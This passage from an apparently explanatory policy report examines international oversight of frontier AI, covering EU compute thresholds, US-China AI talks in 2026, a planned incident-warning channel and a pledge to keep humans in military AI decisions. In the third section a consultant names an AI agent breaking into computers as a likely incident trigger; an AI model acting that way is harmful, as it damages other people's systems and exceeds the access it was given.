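Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can change the threshold without a full vote in Parliament. At the current threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, satellites would already be little help in finding an unreported run.

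### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

A world licence for frontier training would have to cover both the United States and China. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

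The dialogue has no verification mechanism. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange gives neither government a right to check what the other's companies are training. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek trade publication InfoCom, points out that the leaders announced the incident channel without saying which incidents would trigger a warning or what information each side would have to share.

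Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. An incident channel is unlikely to reveal an unlicensed training run, because such a run, unlike a break-in, normally has no victim who may complain.

Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing the reports. Licensing would need similar arrangements for training runs, and a way to check the reports. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results in September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

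In November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outside observers can't see whether an officer ordered a missile launch or software initiated it.
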